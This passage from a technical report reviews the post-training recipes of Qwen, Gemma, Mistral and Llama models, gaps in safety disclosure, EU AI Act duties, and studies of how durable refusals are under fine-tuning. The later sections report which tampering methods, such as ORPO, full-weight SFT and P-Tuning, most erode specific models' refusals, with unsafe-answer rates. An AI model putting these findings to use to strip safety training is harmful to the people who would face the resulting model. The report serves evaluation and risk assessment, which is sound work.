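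During GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each query, and Alibaba gave priority to the queries whose answers varied most in score. If the model refused a harmful request all eight times, the scores would probably be close together and the request would have low priority. A request that it refused four times and answered four times would come much earlier. GRPO may therefore have changed Qwen2.5's behaviour mostly on requests where the SFT model was inconsistent, but outsiders cannot test this without the intermediate checkpoints.

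Mistral used another form of DPO for Ministral 3, a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by online DPO, in which the model writes two new answers to each prompt during training. A reward model then estimates the probability $p$ that the first answer is better. Standard DPO treats one answer as the outright winner, but Mistral weighted both possibilities. Let $m = \beta\,[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)]$ be the margin between the two answers, in the earlier notation for DPO. Leaving aside a rescaling of $\beta$ that the report does not spell out, the loss for one pair is

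$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(m) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. If the reward model assigns a 90 per cent probability that a refusal is better than a harmful answer, the target margin is about 2.2. At 60 per cent, it is about 0.4. Standard DPO corresponds to $p = 1$, so a wider margin always lowers its loss. How strongly Ministral 3 learned to prefer refusals could therefore depend on the reward model's confidence about harmful requests. Mistral describes the format of the reward model's training data but not its subjects or size.

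Ministral 3 also comes in a reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Mistral started from the same pretrained model and trained this version separately, with SFT on worked reasoning, then GRPO, then online DPO. GRPO began with mathematics, code and visual problems, then moved to general prompts. For the general prompts, another language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the answer met. During online DPO, Mistral removed the reasoning before the reward model scored the answer, so the preferences applied only to the final text.

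The bank's engineers can't isolate GRPO's effect on durability by comparing the instruct and reasoning versions, because the two also had different SFT data and each went through its own round of online DPO. Any difference in their refusals after fine-tuning could come from GRPO, the SFT data or the DPO.

### Small models trained on the outputs of large ones

Alibaba used different post-training for the large and small models of Qwen3, its 2025 generation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, but only the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four stages of post-training. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token.

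Alibaba first gave the flagships a "cold start", a short round of SFT on worked solutions to hard problems. An earlier Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, had written most of the solutions. Alibaba then used GRPO on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. A second round of SFT mixed answers with and without visible reasoning, so that users could switch the reasoning off. The final stage was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards came from fixed rules, from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing an answer with a reference, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. The report does not give the size of either SFT dataset.

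The other six models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from the flagships by distillation. They first trained on answers that the teachers had written. Each student then wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, a common form of the distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

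The Qwen3 report mentions the KL divergence but does not specify whether Alibaba used this direction or the reverse. Either way, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher would begin a refusal 70 per cent of the time and a compliant answer 30 per cent of the time. SFT on a single sampled answer would show the student only one of these openings. Distillation would pass on both probabilities, so the student can inherit the teacher's tendency to comply as well as to refuse. These probabilities could affect how durable the student's safety training is, given what Qi and colleagues found about the first few tokens.

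Alibaba found that distillation gave small models better results than the four-stage process with a tenth of the computing time. It judged the results by performance, not by how durable the refusals were. The report does not specify which of the two teachers was used for each of the six students, or describe the prompts used for distillation. If few of those prompts were harmful, the students saw few of their teachers' refusals.

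Only the two flagship Qwen3 models had their own GRPO stage. Qwen3-8B, which the bank is much more likely to fine-tune, is one of six models distilled from them. Alibaba released base weights for the distilled models but not for the flagships, so outsiders can measure what post-training added only in the distilled models.

Alibaba changed the recipe again for Qwen3-VL, a later family that also handles images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT, distillation from a stronger model using only text, and then reinforcement learning, first for reasoning and then for general use. For the small Qwen3 models, distillation had replaced reinforcement learning rather than preceding it. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists open-weight models from both generations as well as closed ones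 such as Qwen3.6-Plus.

Google uses distillation even earlier, during pretraining. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion pretraining tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. At each position in the text, Google sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher model's probabilities, and trained the student to match the teacher on those tokens. The report's description of this step does not identify the teacher.

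Gemma 3's post-training began with more distillation, from a "large IT teacher", meaning an instruction-tuned model that the report does not name. Reinforcement learning followed, based on "improved versions" of three methods, with no account of the improvements:

- BOND trains a model to write answers like the best of several samples, so that it does not have to generate several each time.
- WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one, which is harder for the model in training to exploit.
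- WARP averages the weights of several models after reinforcement learning.

Earlier Gemma models also combined several methods. Google trained the first Gemma, from early 2024, with SFT and RLHF. Its report on Gemma 2, published later that year, also lists distillation from a larger model and checkpoint averaging. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the pretraining totals for Gemma 2 as 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. It lists SFT, RLHF and merging (checkpoint averaging) as the post-training methods, but a footnote describes the released chat model only as the output of SFT.

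Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by shrinking a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1. It cut that model from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion by removing the layers that changed the activations least and narrowing the rest. It then trained the smaller network to match the output probabilities of Mistral Small 3.1, and repeated the process to get the 8B and 3B models. This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Because all three sizes derive from the same model, they are not independent examples of how a recipe turns out.

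Mistral's report is not entirely clear about which version of Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher during pretraining. The pseudocode uses the same name for the teacher and the starting model, which is the base version. But in an experiment with the 3B model, the instruct version was the better teacher for mathematics and code, and Mistral writes that such findings influenced its choices. If the instruct version taught the released models, they may have learned to refuse some requests before post-training started. Researchers who treated the Ministral 3 base models as having had no safety training would then underestimate how much refusal behavior pretraining and post-training together had added.

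Qwen3 raises a similar problem because Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of its pretraining text. Most of that text was material such as textbooks, questions and answers, and code, which may contain no refusals. Still, researchers who want to measure how much safety post-training adds should test the base model rather than assume it starts with none.

Mistral's SFT stage for the instruct models was also distillation, from Mistral Medium 3, a larger model with unreleased weights. (In one place, *Ministral 3* names the teacher as Medium 3.1.) Mistral compared two internal versions of this teacher, one trained with SFT only and one that also had preference training. Students of the second version performed substantially better, even after their own preference training. The comparison concerned general performance, but it shows that a stage labelled SFT can pass the effects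 of preference training on to a student. Comparing the student's checkpoints before and after its own DPO would therefore miss whatever the teacher's preference training had already contributed.

### Safety training that the reports do not mention

When a report does not mention safety training, readers cannot tell whether the model had any. Some of these models behave as if they did. The developer may have included refusals in the SFT data without mentioning them, a reward model may have given harmful answers low scores, or a student model may have learned refusals from its teacher's outputs. Each of these would change the weights differently, and perhaps make the safety behavior more or less durable.

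Mistral was unusually clear about its first model. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes the instruct version, which was fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, as a simple and preliminary demonstration that users could easily fine-tune the base model. Mistral stated on release that the instruct version had no moderation mechanisms. The paper also reports that, with a system prompt asking for safe and respectful answers, the model declined all 175 harmful requests in Mistral's test set.

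The statement shows that Mistral made no serious attempt at safety training, but Mistral 7B Instruct may still have been trained on some refusals. Public instruction datasets often contain answers from other chat models, and some of those answers are refusals. Mistral did not list the datasets it used, so outsiders cannot count the refusals in them. If the bank's engineers found that this model lost its refusals quickly, they would learn little about SFT as a method, because the model had few refusals to begin with.

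*Ministral 3* contains no comparable statement. It describes pruning, distillation, SFT, online DPO and GRPO, but not safety data, a refusal policy or a safety evaluation. The SFT teacher had itself been preference-trained, and if it refused harmful requests, Ministral 3 could have learned to refuse them too. The reward model may also have scored refusals higher. Reading the omission as "no safety training" would group Ministral 3 with Mistral 7B Instruct, although their post-training had almost nothing in common.

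Mistral reports that its 3B base model was more sensitive to training settings than the 8B and 14B models. If all three are fine-tuned at the same learning rate, the 3B model might lose more of its refusals simply because that rate disturbs it more.

Less information is public about newer Mistral models. *Beyond Passing Tests* dates the open-weight Mistral Small 4 to March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 to April. NVIDIA's model card *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the collection of the training data as "Undisclosed", as does NVIDIA's entry for Meta's Muse Glimmer.

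Alibaba disclosed less about safety in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. Harmlessness was one of six criteria for the Qwen2.5 reward model. The corresponding section of the Qwen3 report describes preference training as a way to improve helpfulness, engagement and style, and does not mention harmful requests. The report names no safety step in the four post-training stages or in distillation, and it does not show whether Alibaba kept or changed the harmlessness criterion. Alibaba did label more than 30 trillion pretraining tokens for safety and other properties, so it could filter them or adjust the mix.

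Google mentions safety in every Gemma report, but in general terms. For Gemma 3, it used reward functions that improved several abilities "while minimizing model harmfulness", and removed unsafe or toxic answers from the post-training data. It also added examples of refusals, but to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements). Learning not to guess someone's date of birth is different from learning not to help with a burglary, and searching the report for the word "refusals" would not distinguish the two.

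The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. It describes the post-training approach only as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The safety section lists the kinds of content that Google's policies forbid, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. It attributes compliance to filtered training data, evaluations and "train-time mitigations", but does not name the mitigations. They may include the Gemma 3 reward functions, if Google kept those.

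Google reports that Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few violations and few unjustified refusals, but it gives no figures. Google ran the tests without external safety filters, so the results reflect how the weights themselves behave. Engineers who need the initial violation rate would have to measure it themselves.

The same report gives precise engineering details: the number of chips used to train each model (10,240 for the 31B), the size of each component and the memory each compressed version needs. The report's brevity therefore doesn't fully explain why details about safety are missing. The report also omits the number of pretraining tokens, which Google had published for Gemma 3.

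### Disclosure by model generation

The table shows what each developer disclosed about each generation, including the two Llama generations that Meta documented in detail. "Disclosed" means the developer published enough to describe the item for the released models, at least in outline. "Partly" means the developer named a method, type or range but left out something needed to describe the released models. "Safety data" covers post-training only. "Released checkpoints" would count as fully disclosed only if the developer released the weights from the end of every stage.

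| Generation | Pretraining tokens | Stages | Safety data | Teacher model | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Disclosed: 2 trillion | Disclosed: SFT, rejection sampling, PPO | Partly: steps described, no share for each version | Disclosed: 70B model for smaller sizes | Partly: base and chat |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Disclosed: about 15 trillion | Disclosed: six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Partly: types of prompt, no amounts | Partly: 405B model, role only outlined | Partly: base and instruct |
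| Qwen2.5 (2024) | Disclosed: 18 trillion | Disclosed: SFT, DPO, GRPO | Partly: harmlessness criterion, no amounts | Partly: Qwen2 models for synthetic pretraining data | Partly: base and instruct |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Disclosed: 36 trillion | Disclosed: four stages for flagships, distillation for the rest | Not disclosed | Partly: two teachers, not matched to students | Partly: final models, base models for six sizes |
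| Gemma (2024) | Disclosed: up to 6 trillion | Disclosed: SFT, RLHF | Partly: filtering, no amounts | Not disclosed | Partly: base and instruct |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Disclosed: 2, 8 and 13 trillion | Disclosed: SFT with distillation, RLHF, merging | Partly: methods, no amounts | Partly: a larger model, unnamed | Partly: base and instruct |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Disclosed: 2 to 14 trillion by size | Partly: distillation, then modified BOND, WARM and WARP | Partly: reward against harmfulness, no amounts | Partly: a large instruction-tuned model, unnamed | Partly: base and instruct |
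| Gemma 4 (2026) | Not disclosed | Partly: "similar" to Gemma 3 | Partly: filtering, unnamed mitigations | Not disclosed | Partly: base and instruct |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Not disclosed | Disclosed: SFT on public data | Partly: no moderation mechanisms, datasets not listed | Not disclosed | Partly: base and instruct |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | Partly: 1 to 3 trillion, not by size | Disclosed: SFT and online DPO, with GRPO for reasoning | Not disclosed | Partly: models named, versions unclear | Partly: base, instruct and reasoning |

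The stages column is the most complete, which helps explain why researchers so often describe a model by its methods. No entry in the safety data column is a full disclosure, so two models with identical entries under "stages" could have been trained on very different numbers of refusals, such as a thousand and a hundred thousand.

Entries in the same category also represent different amounts of disclosure, which a count of the cells would hide. Meta and Google are both marked "partly" for safety data, but Meta gives a step-by-step description and a controlled experiment for Llama 2, while Google gives two sentences for Gemma 4.

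### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about their models. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies.

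All the developers discussed here scored low in 2025. Google received 41, Meta 31 (down from 60 the year before), Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18 (down from 55). IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM also releases open-weight models, so publishing weights does not prevent a company from publishing the rest.

The average fell partly because the test was harder. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, so the two averages are not exactly comparable. The index scores one flagship model per company. Google's was a Gemini model, which has closed weights, so the score of 41 does not apply to Gemma.

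The scores are only a rough guide for studying durability. A company could gain many points by describing its energy use, usage policy and labour suppliers without revealing how many refusals it used in SFT. Mistral has one of the lowest overall scores, yet *Ministral 3* describes its teachers and training stages in some detail. The low averages do show that the gaps in these reports are part of a wider pattern, which has not been improving.

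### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models, including these language models, since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover the training process and methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the data, including its origin, how the developer selected it and the number of data points. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.

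The engineers could answer many of their questions with documentation of that kind, but the law does not require developers to publish it. The law also exempts many open-weight models from both duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model can qualify without being fully open, because the developer does not have to release training data or code.

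The type of licence therefore matters. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that limit use to research or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users. Ministral 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has neither restriction. Most Qwen2.5 sizes also use Apache 2.0, but the 3B model has a research licence and the 72B model has Alibaba's own.

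Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. A common estimate for pretraining is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use for each token and $D$ the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 15 trillion tokens, this gives $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, well above the threshold. It gives about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Qwen2.5-72B, $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ for Qwen3-32B and $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ for Gemma 3 27B, all below it. For Gemma 4 31B outsiders cannot complete the sum, although the model would need some 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. These figures leave out post-training and the cost of generating synthetic data.

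Developers of models above the threshold must also document their adversarial testing and how they adapted the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. This requirement is the closest thing to a legal duty to record safety training. It covers the largest models, but the small models that most users fine-tune are usually exempt.

On its governance page for *Mistral Large 3.0*, Mistral AI classifies the base and instruct versions, both from 2 December 2025, as general-purpose AI models and offers their documentation as a download.

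Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template for the summary covers post-training data, including synthetic data made for distillation or alignment. A completed summary could therefore help identify a teacher model that a technical report left unnamed. However, the summary describes the data in broad categories, and developers do not have to state how many refusals it contains or at which stage they used them.

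## Released models compared under fine-tuning and other tampering

Outsiders can compare the durability of released models by fine-tuning each one in the same way, even without knowing how the developers trained them. The bank's engineers could look up their two models in such studies before running their own tests. Three recent studies together cover Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. All three are observational, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning but had no control over how the developers had trained the models before release.

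### The worst case for 21 models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful a determined attacker could make each of 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The other 16 were base and post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral models.

The team tampered with every model in nine ways. In two, they fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user would, and in six they fine-tuned it on harmful data. In the last, they left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal representation of a request while it was answering.

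With the same learning rate for all models, one might look durable only because that rate happened not to suit it. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result, provided that the model had not lost more than a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Let $m_{a,c}$ be model $m$ after attack $a$ with settings $c$, $S$ its StrongREJECT score and $U$ its accuracy. The reported figure is

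$$H(m,a) = \max_{c}\; S(m_{a,c}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(m_{a,c}) \ge 0.9\, U(m).$$

Without the cap on lost accuracy, the search sometimes picked a broken model. In one case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among the 7B and 8B models without special defences, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and the averages over the malicious attacks from 0.82 to 0.85. Those ranges are too narrow to rank the families. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 as released and ended at 0.90, about the same as models with much more safety training. (Its base version scored 0.31 before tampering, probably because it followed instructions poorly and often wrote incoherent text.)

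A smaller experiment on defences shows how a strong attack can make models look alike. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a much weaker attack, then ran that attack on Qwen3-8B with and without the defence. The undefended model scored 0.56 and the defended one 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82.

Of the five variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct built to resist tampering, only TAR clearly differed from the original. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower, and after malicious tampering it refused 38 per cent of requests, compared with 10 per cent for the original. However, TAR was much less capable even before tampering, scoring 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro against about 45 per cent for the original.

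### Base and post-trained versions after tampering

Hossain and colleagues found that after the same tampering, post-trained Qwen3 was less harmful than its base version, but post-trained Llama 3 was more harmful than its base version. The Llama 3 result is somewhat surprising because post-training adds most of a model's refusals. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over the malicious attacks, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers.

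| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

These scores come from a small judge model that runs locally. The team's main judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores overall, but the differences went in the same directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small judge was trained to reproduce scores from the same rubric.

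The rubric helps explain the reversal. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific ($s$) and convincing ($v$) the answer is, the StrongREJECT score is

$$S = (1-r)\,\frac{s+v-2}{8}.$$

A model can therefore score lower because it refuses more often or because its harmful answers are worse. Both happened with Qwen3-4B. After malicious tampering, the post-trained version refused 15 per cent of requests, compared with 9 per cent for the base version, and its answers were slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.76 and 0.84, the same scores as the main judge's. The extra refusals account for more than half of the gap. For Qwen3-8B, refusals were nearly equal at 11 and 10 per cent, so most of the small gap came from the quality of the answers.

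The base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B both refused 10 per cent of requests after tampering. The instruct version had a higher overall score only because it gave slightly better answers when it complied. At 1B, the instruct version also refused less often than the base version (12 per cent against 20). Engineers who care about refusals would therefore draw different conclusions from the refusal rates than from the overall scores, especially for the 8B models, which they are more likely to use.

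Hossain and colleagues are cautious about the reversal. They describe the post-trained Qwen3 models as "not very clearly safer" because the worst-case scores differed little (0.85 against 0.89 at 4B), and they conclude only that there might be some improvement. They call the increase for Llama 3 at 3B and 8B very modest.

Answer quality also affects comparisons between model sizes. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12 and 10 per cent). The smaller model seemed more resistant because it was less able to give detailed, convincing answers.

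Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter search on two larger models. Under one type of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83. A second attack, tried only on Qwen3, gave 0.88 at 32B and 0.89 at 8B. These experiments, which they call preliminary, show that larger models are vulnerable too, but one or two attacks on two models are too few to establish how durability changes with size.

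The cap on lost accuracy adds some noise to all these figures, because the team measured accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that gets 45 per cent right, the margin of error is about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop the cap allows, so a borderline result could count or not by chance.

### Ordinary fine-tuning of four chat models

The bank wants to improve customer service, not remove refusals. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-7B-it on harmless conversations. They chose these model families and the fine-tuning methods by counting which ones people used most on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

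All four methods train only a small number of new parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it learns two thin matrices, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$), and the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Taraghi and colleagues set $r$ to 4. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, the correction then has 32,768 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$ itself. IA³, another method, learns vectors that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. LoRA and IA³ are called adapter-based. The two prompt-based methods, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, leave the network unchanged and learn a sequence of vectors that goes in front of every request.

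The team combined each method with six settings that differed in dataset, number of passes through the data, learning rate, and whether training used SFT or DPO. They repeated every combination three times. They could not run DPO on Gemma for technical reasons, so Gemma had 48 fine-tuned variants and the other models had 72 each, for a total of 264. They then removed 10 variants that failed to produce valid output and 19 that could no longer hold a sensible conversation, leaving 235.

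To measure safety, the team used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, label each answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 answered 93.94 per cent of the requests safely, Gemma 92.12, Qwen2.5 83.94 and Mistral 55.15. The team reports results after fine-tuning as changes from these scores.

Averaged over all variants, safety fell by 2.58 points, not a statistically significant change. Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline, and it got worse in all 11 categories. Qwen2.5 had the largest average gain. Llama 3 was the most stable across methods. Mistral's results varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points, compared with 5.82 for Qwen2.5. LoRA and IA³ often made Mistral safer, while prompt-based tuning, especially P-Tuning, caused its largest drops.

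Statistical significance is a weak basis for choosing between Mistral and Gemma. The test detects changes that lean consistently in one direction, and Mistral's gains and losses partly cancelled out. Its results varied so widely that one fine-tuned Mistral could easily end up ten points less safe than the original. When Taraghi and colleagues compared the models directly, the only significant difference was between Qwen2.5 and Gemma, so Gemma's decline was not significantly greater than Llama 3's or Mistral's.

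Gemma's results may also look worse because it had no DPO runs, while DPO made up a third of the planned runs for the other three models. DPO results varied much less than SFT results, with a standard deviation of 3.45 points against 9.85. But the average difference between DPO and SFT was less than two points, so the missing runs are unlikely to explain all of Gemma's decline.

Llama 3's stability needs a similar qualification, because its results include very few runs with Prompt-Tuning, a method that made the other models less safe on average. Of the 18 Llama 3 variants planned with Prompt-Tuning, two failed to produce valid output and 13 more were among the 19 variants removed for poor conversation, leaving at most three. It was reasonable to exclude these variants.

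The team repeated part of the study with 96 models fine-tuned on harmless programming tasks. Overall safety fell significantly, and the drops did not differ significantly from those in matched runs on conversations. The risk to the bank is therefore not limited to one kind of harmless data, although neither programming tasks nor general chat closely resembles customer-service dialogues.

### Harmful fine-tuning of four chat models

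In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of training models on harmful data. They tested four models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B-it and GLM-4-9B-Chat, the last from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The training data consisted of 390 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.

Four of the six main methods used SFT with adapters, namely LoRA, two LoRA variants and IA³. The other two were DPO and ORPO, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. The team also ran SFT on all the weights for comparison. They tested each model on 1,900 other harmful questions and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three judge models classified it that way. When people checked 200 answers, they agreed with the automatic verdict 84 per cent of the time.

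The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | As released | SFT with adapters | DPO | SFT on all weights | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 2 to 11 | 23 | 51 | 80 |
| GLM-4 9B | 25 | 34 to 75 | 43 | 80 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 52 to 76 | 41 | 74 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 56 to 78 | 60 | 79 | 77 |

Gemma 2 was the safest of the four models at the start and after every kind of training except ORPO. SFT with adapters barely affected it, while the same training, at its most effective, brought the other three to between 75 and 78 per cent unsafe answers. After ORPO, Gemma 2 gave the most unsafe answers of the four. Its rate was only three points above Mistral's, which is close to the sampling error, but it had started 51 points below. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only LoRA, they would have reported that Gemma 2 was almost impossible to corrupt.

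The result held on a second, smaller set of harmful data. Only ORPO had a large effect on Gemma 2, raising its share of unsafe answers from 2 to 54 per cent.

More surprisingly, some training on safe answers also made Gemma 2 less safe. The team tried to repair versions that harmful training had hardly changed, but LoRA, a LoRA variant and ORPO all increased the share of unsafe answers. Evidently, a model that withstands one kind of harmful training can still become less likely to refuse after training meant to make it safer.

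As released, the four models had different weak spots. For example, Mistral answered many questions about malware and fraud, while Gemma 2 answered almost no harmful questions in any category. Once training had succeeded in making the models harmful, these differences largely disappeared, so a model's original weak spots did little to predict its later ones. The models became unsafe in much the same categories, whichever developer had trained them, and the pattern changed when the team switched to the other harmful dataset.

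The team mostly used the default settings of two software libraries, with one learning rate for SFT and another for DPO and ORPO, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model. Gemma 2's low scores under SFT with adapters may therefore mean its safety was durable, or that those settings suited it badly. A search like the one in TamperBench could distinguish between these explanations, but that benchmark included no Gemma models.

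### Why the rankings disagree

The next table compares the results. For harmless fine-tuning, it shows the change from each model's starting point. The last column gives the average share of unsafe answers across the six main methods, calculated from the published scores. GLM-4, which only Zhang and colleagues tested, came second on that average with 56 per cent.

| Family | Worst case (Hossain and colleagues) | Harmless fine-tuning (Taraghi and colleagues) | Harmful fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) |
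|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3 8B: 0.88 | Llama 3 8B: most stable across methods | Llama 3.1 8B: 65%, third of four |
| Qwen | Qwen3 8B: 0.89 to 0.90 | Qwen2.5 7B: largest average gain | Not tested |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 0.90 | Mistral 7B: most variable | Mistral 7B: 70%, fourth of four |
| Gemma | Not tested | Gemma 7B: only significant decline | Gemma 2 9B: 21%, first of four |

Gemma has the weakest record in one column and the strongest in another, so a model's family does not predict how durable its safety is. At least four differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

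The most obvious difference is the generation of the model. Google changed the recipe between Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, so the later model may simply be more durable. The same caution applies to Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose recipes differ substantially, and even to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Taraghi et al. and Zhang et al. tested only one model in common, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

The studies also used different kinds of tampering, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Both used LoRA and IA³. Under these methods, Gemma 7B's safety stayed close to its starting level with harmless data, and Gemma 2's changed little even with harmful data. Gemma 7B's safety declined most visibly under the prompt-based methods, which nobody tried on Gemma 2. Gemma 2's safety broke down under ORPO and SFT on all weights, which nobody tried on Gemma 7B. The two models might have behaved much the same in the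 same tests.

A small change in method can alter a result. In one of Taraghi and colleagues' settings, P-Tuning with a learned sequence of 20 vectors lowered safety by an average of 15.3 points across the four models, but when they reran it with 50 vectors, safety rose by an average of 2.3 points. Since P-Tuning contributed to Gemma's poor result, a different default length might have changed Gemma's place in the ranking.

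A model's starting safety score limits how far fine-tuning can move it. Gemma 7B began at 92.12 per cent, so it could gain at most about 8 points but lose 92, while Mistral had room to gain 45. If fine-tuning moved both scores roughly at random, Gemma would be more likely to show an average decline. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 started slightly higher than Gemma 7B and did not decline significantly. But Mistral's gains under LoRA and IA³ are less impressive given how much room it had to improve.

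The order of models can reverse depending on whether they are ranked by change in safety or by final safety. Taraghi and colleagues rank them by change, so a model can decline the most and still be among the safest. In the part of their data for which they give the order of final scores, Llama 3 was safest, followed by Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so Gemma kept second place despite its decline.

The same measure of change also gives an odd result for harmful fine-tuning. On average over the six main methods, the share of unsafe answers rose by 17 percentage points for Mistral, 19 for Gemma 2, 29 for Llama 3.1 and 31 for GLM-4. Mistral would rank as the most durable because it had little safety to lose, even though 70 per cent of its answers were unsafe after the fine-tuning. Ranking the models by the share of safe answers they kept puts Gemma 2 back in first place, with 81 per cent compared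 with Mistral's 64.

The studies also use different test questions and judges. Taraghi and colleagues counted 45 per cent of Mistral's answers as unsafe before any fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues counted 53 per cent for the same released model. The starting figures for Llama were much further apart, at 6 per cent for Llama 3 and 35 per cent for Llama 3.1. Part of that gap may reflect the newer version, but the test alone can shift a score by several points, as it did for Mistral. When Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rejudge some of the answers, the overall order of the four models stayed the same, but Gemma and Qwen2.5 swapped places under Prompt-Tuning.

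Running both Gemma generations through both sets of tests would show how much each difference contributed. The bank would learn more by fine-tuning its own two candidates on part of the customer-service data, with the method it plans to use, and repeating the runs a few times. Published rankings can't replace this, because none of the three studies used the bank's data and many of the tested models have since been superseded.

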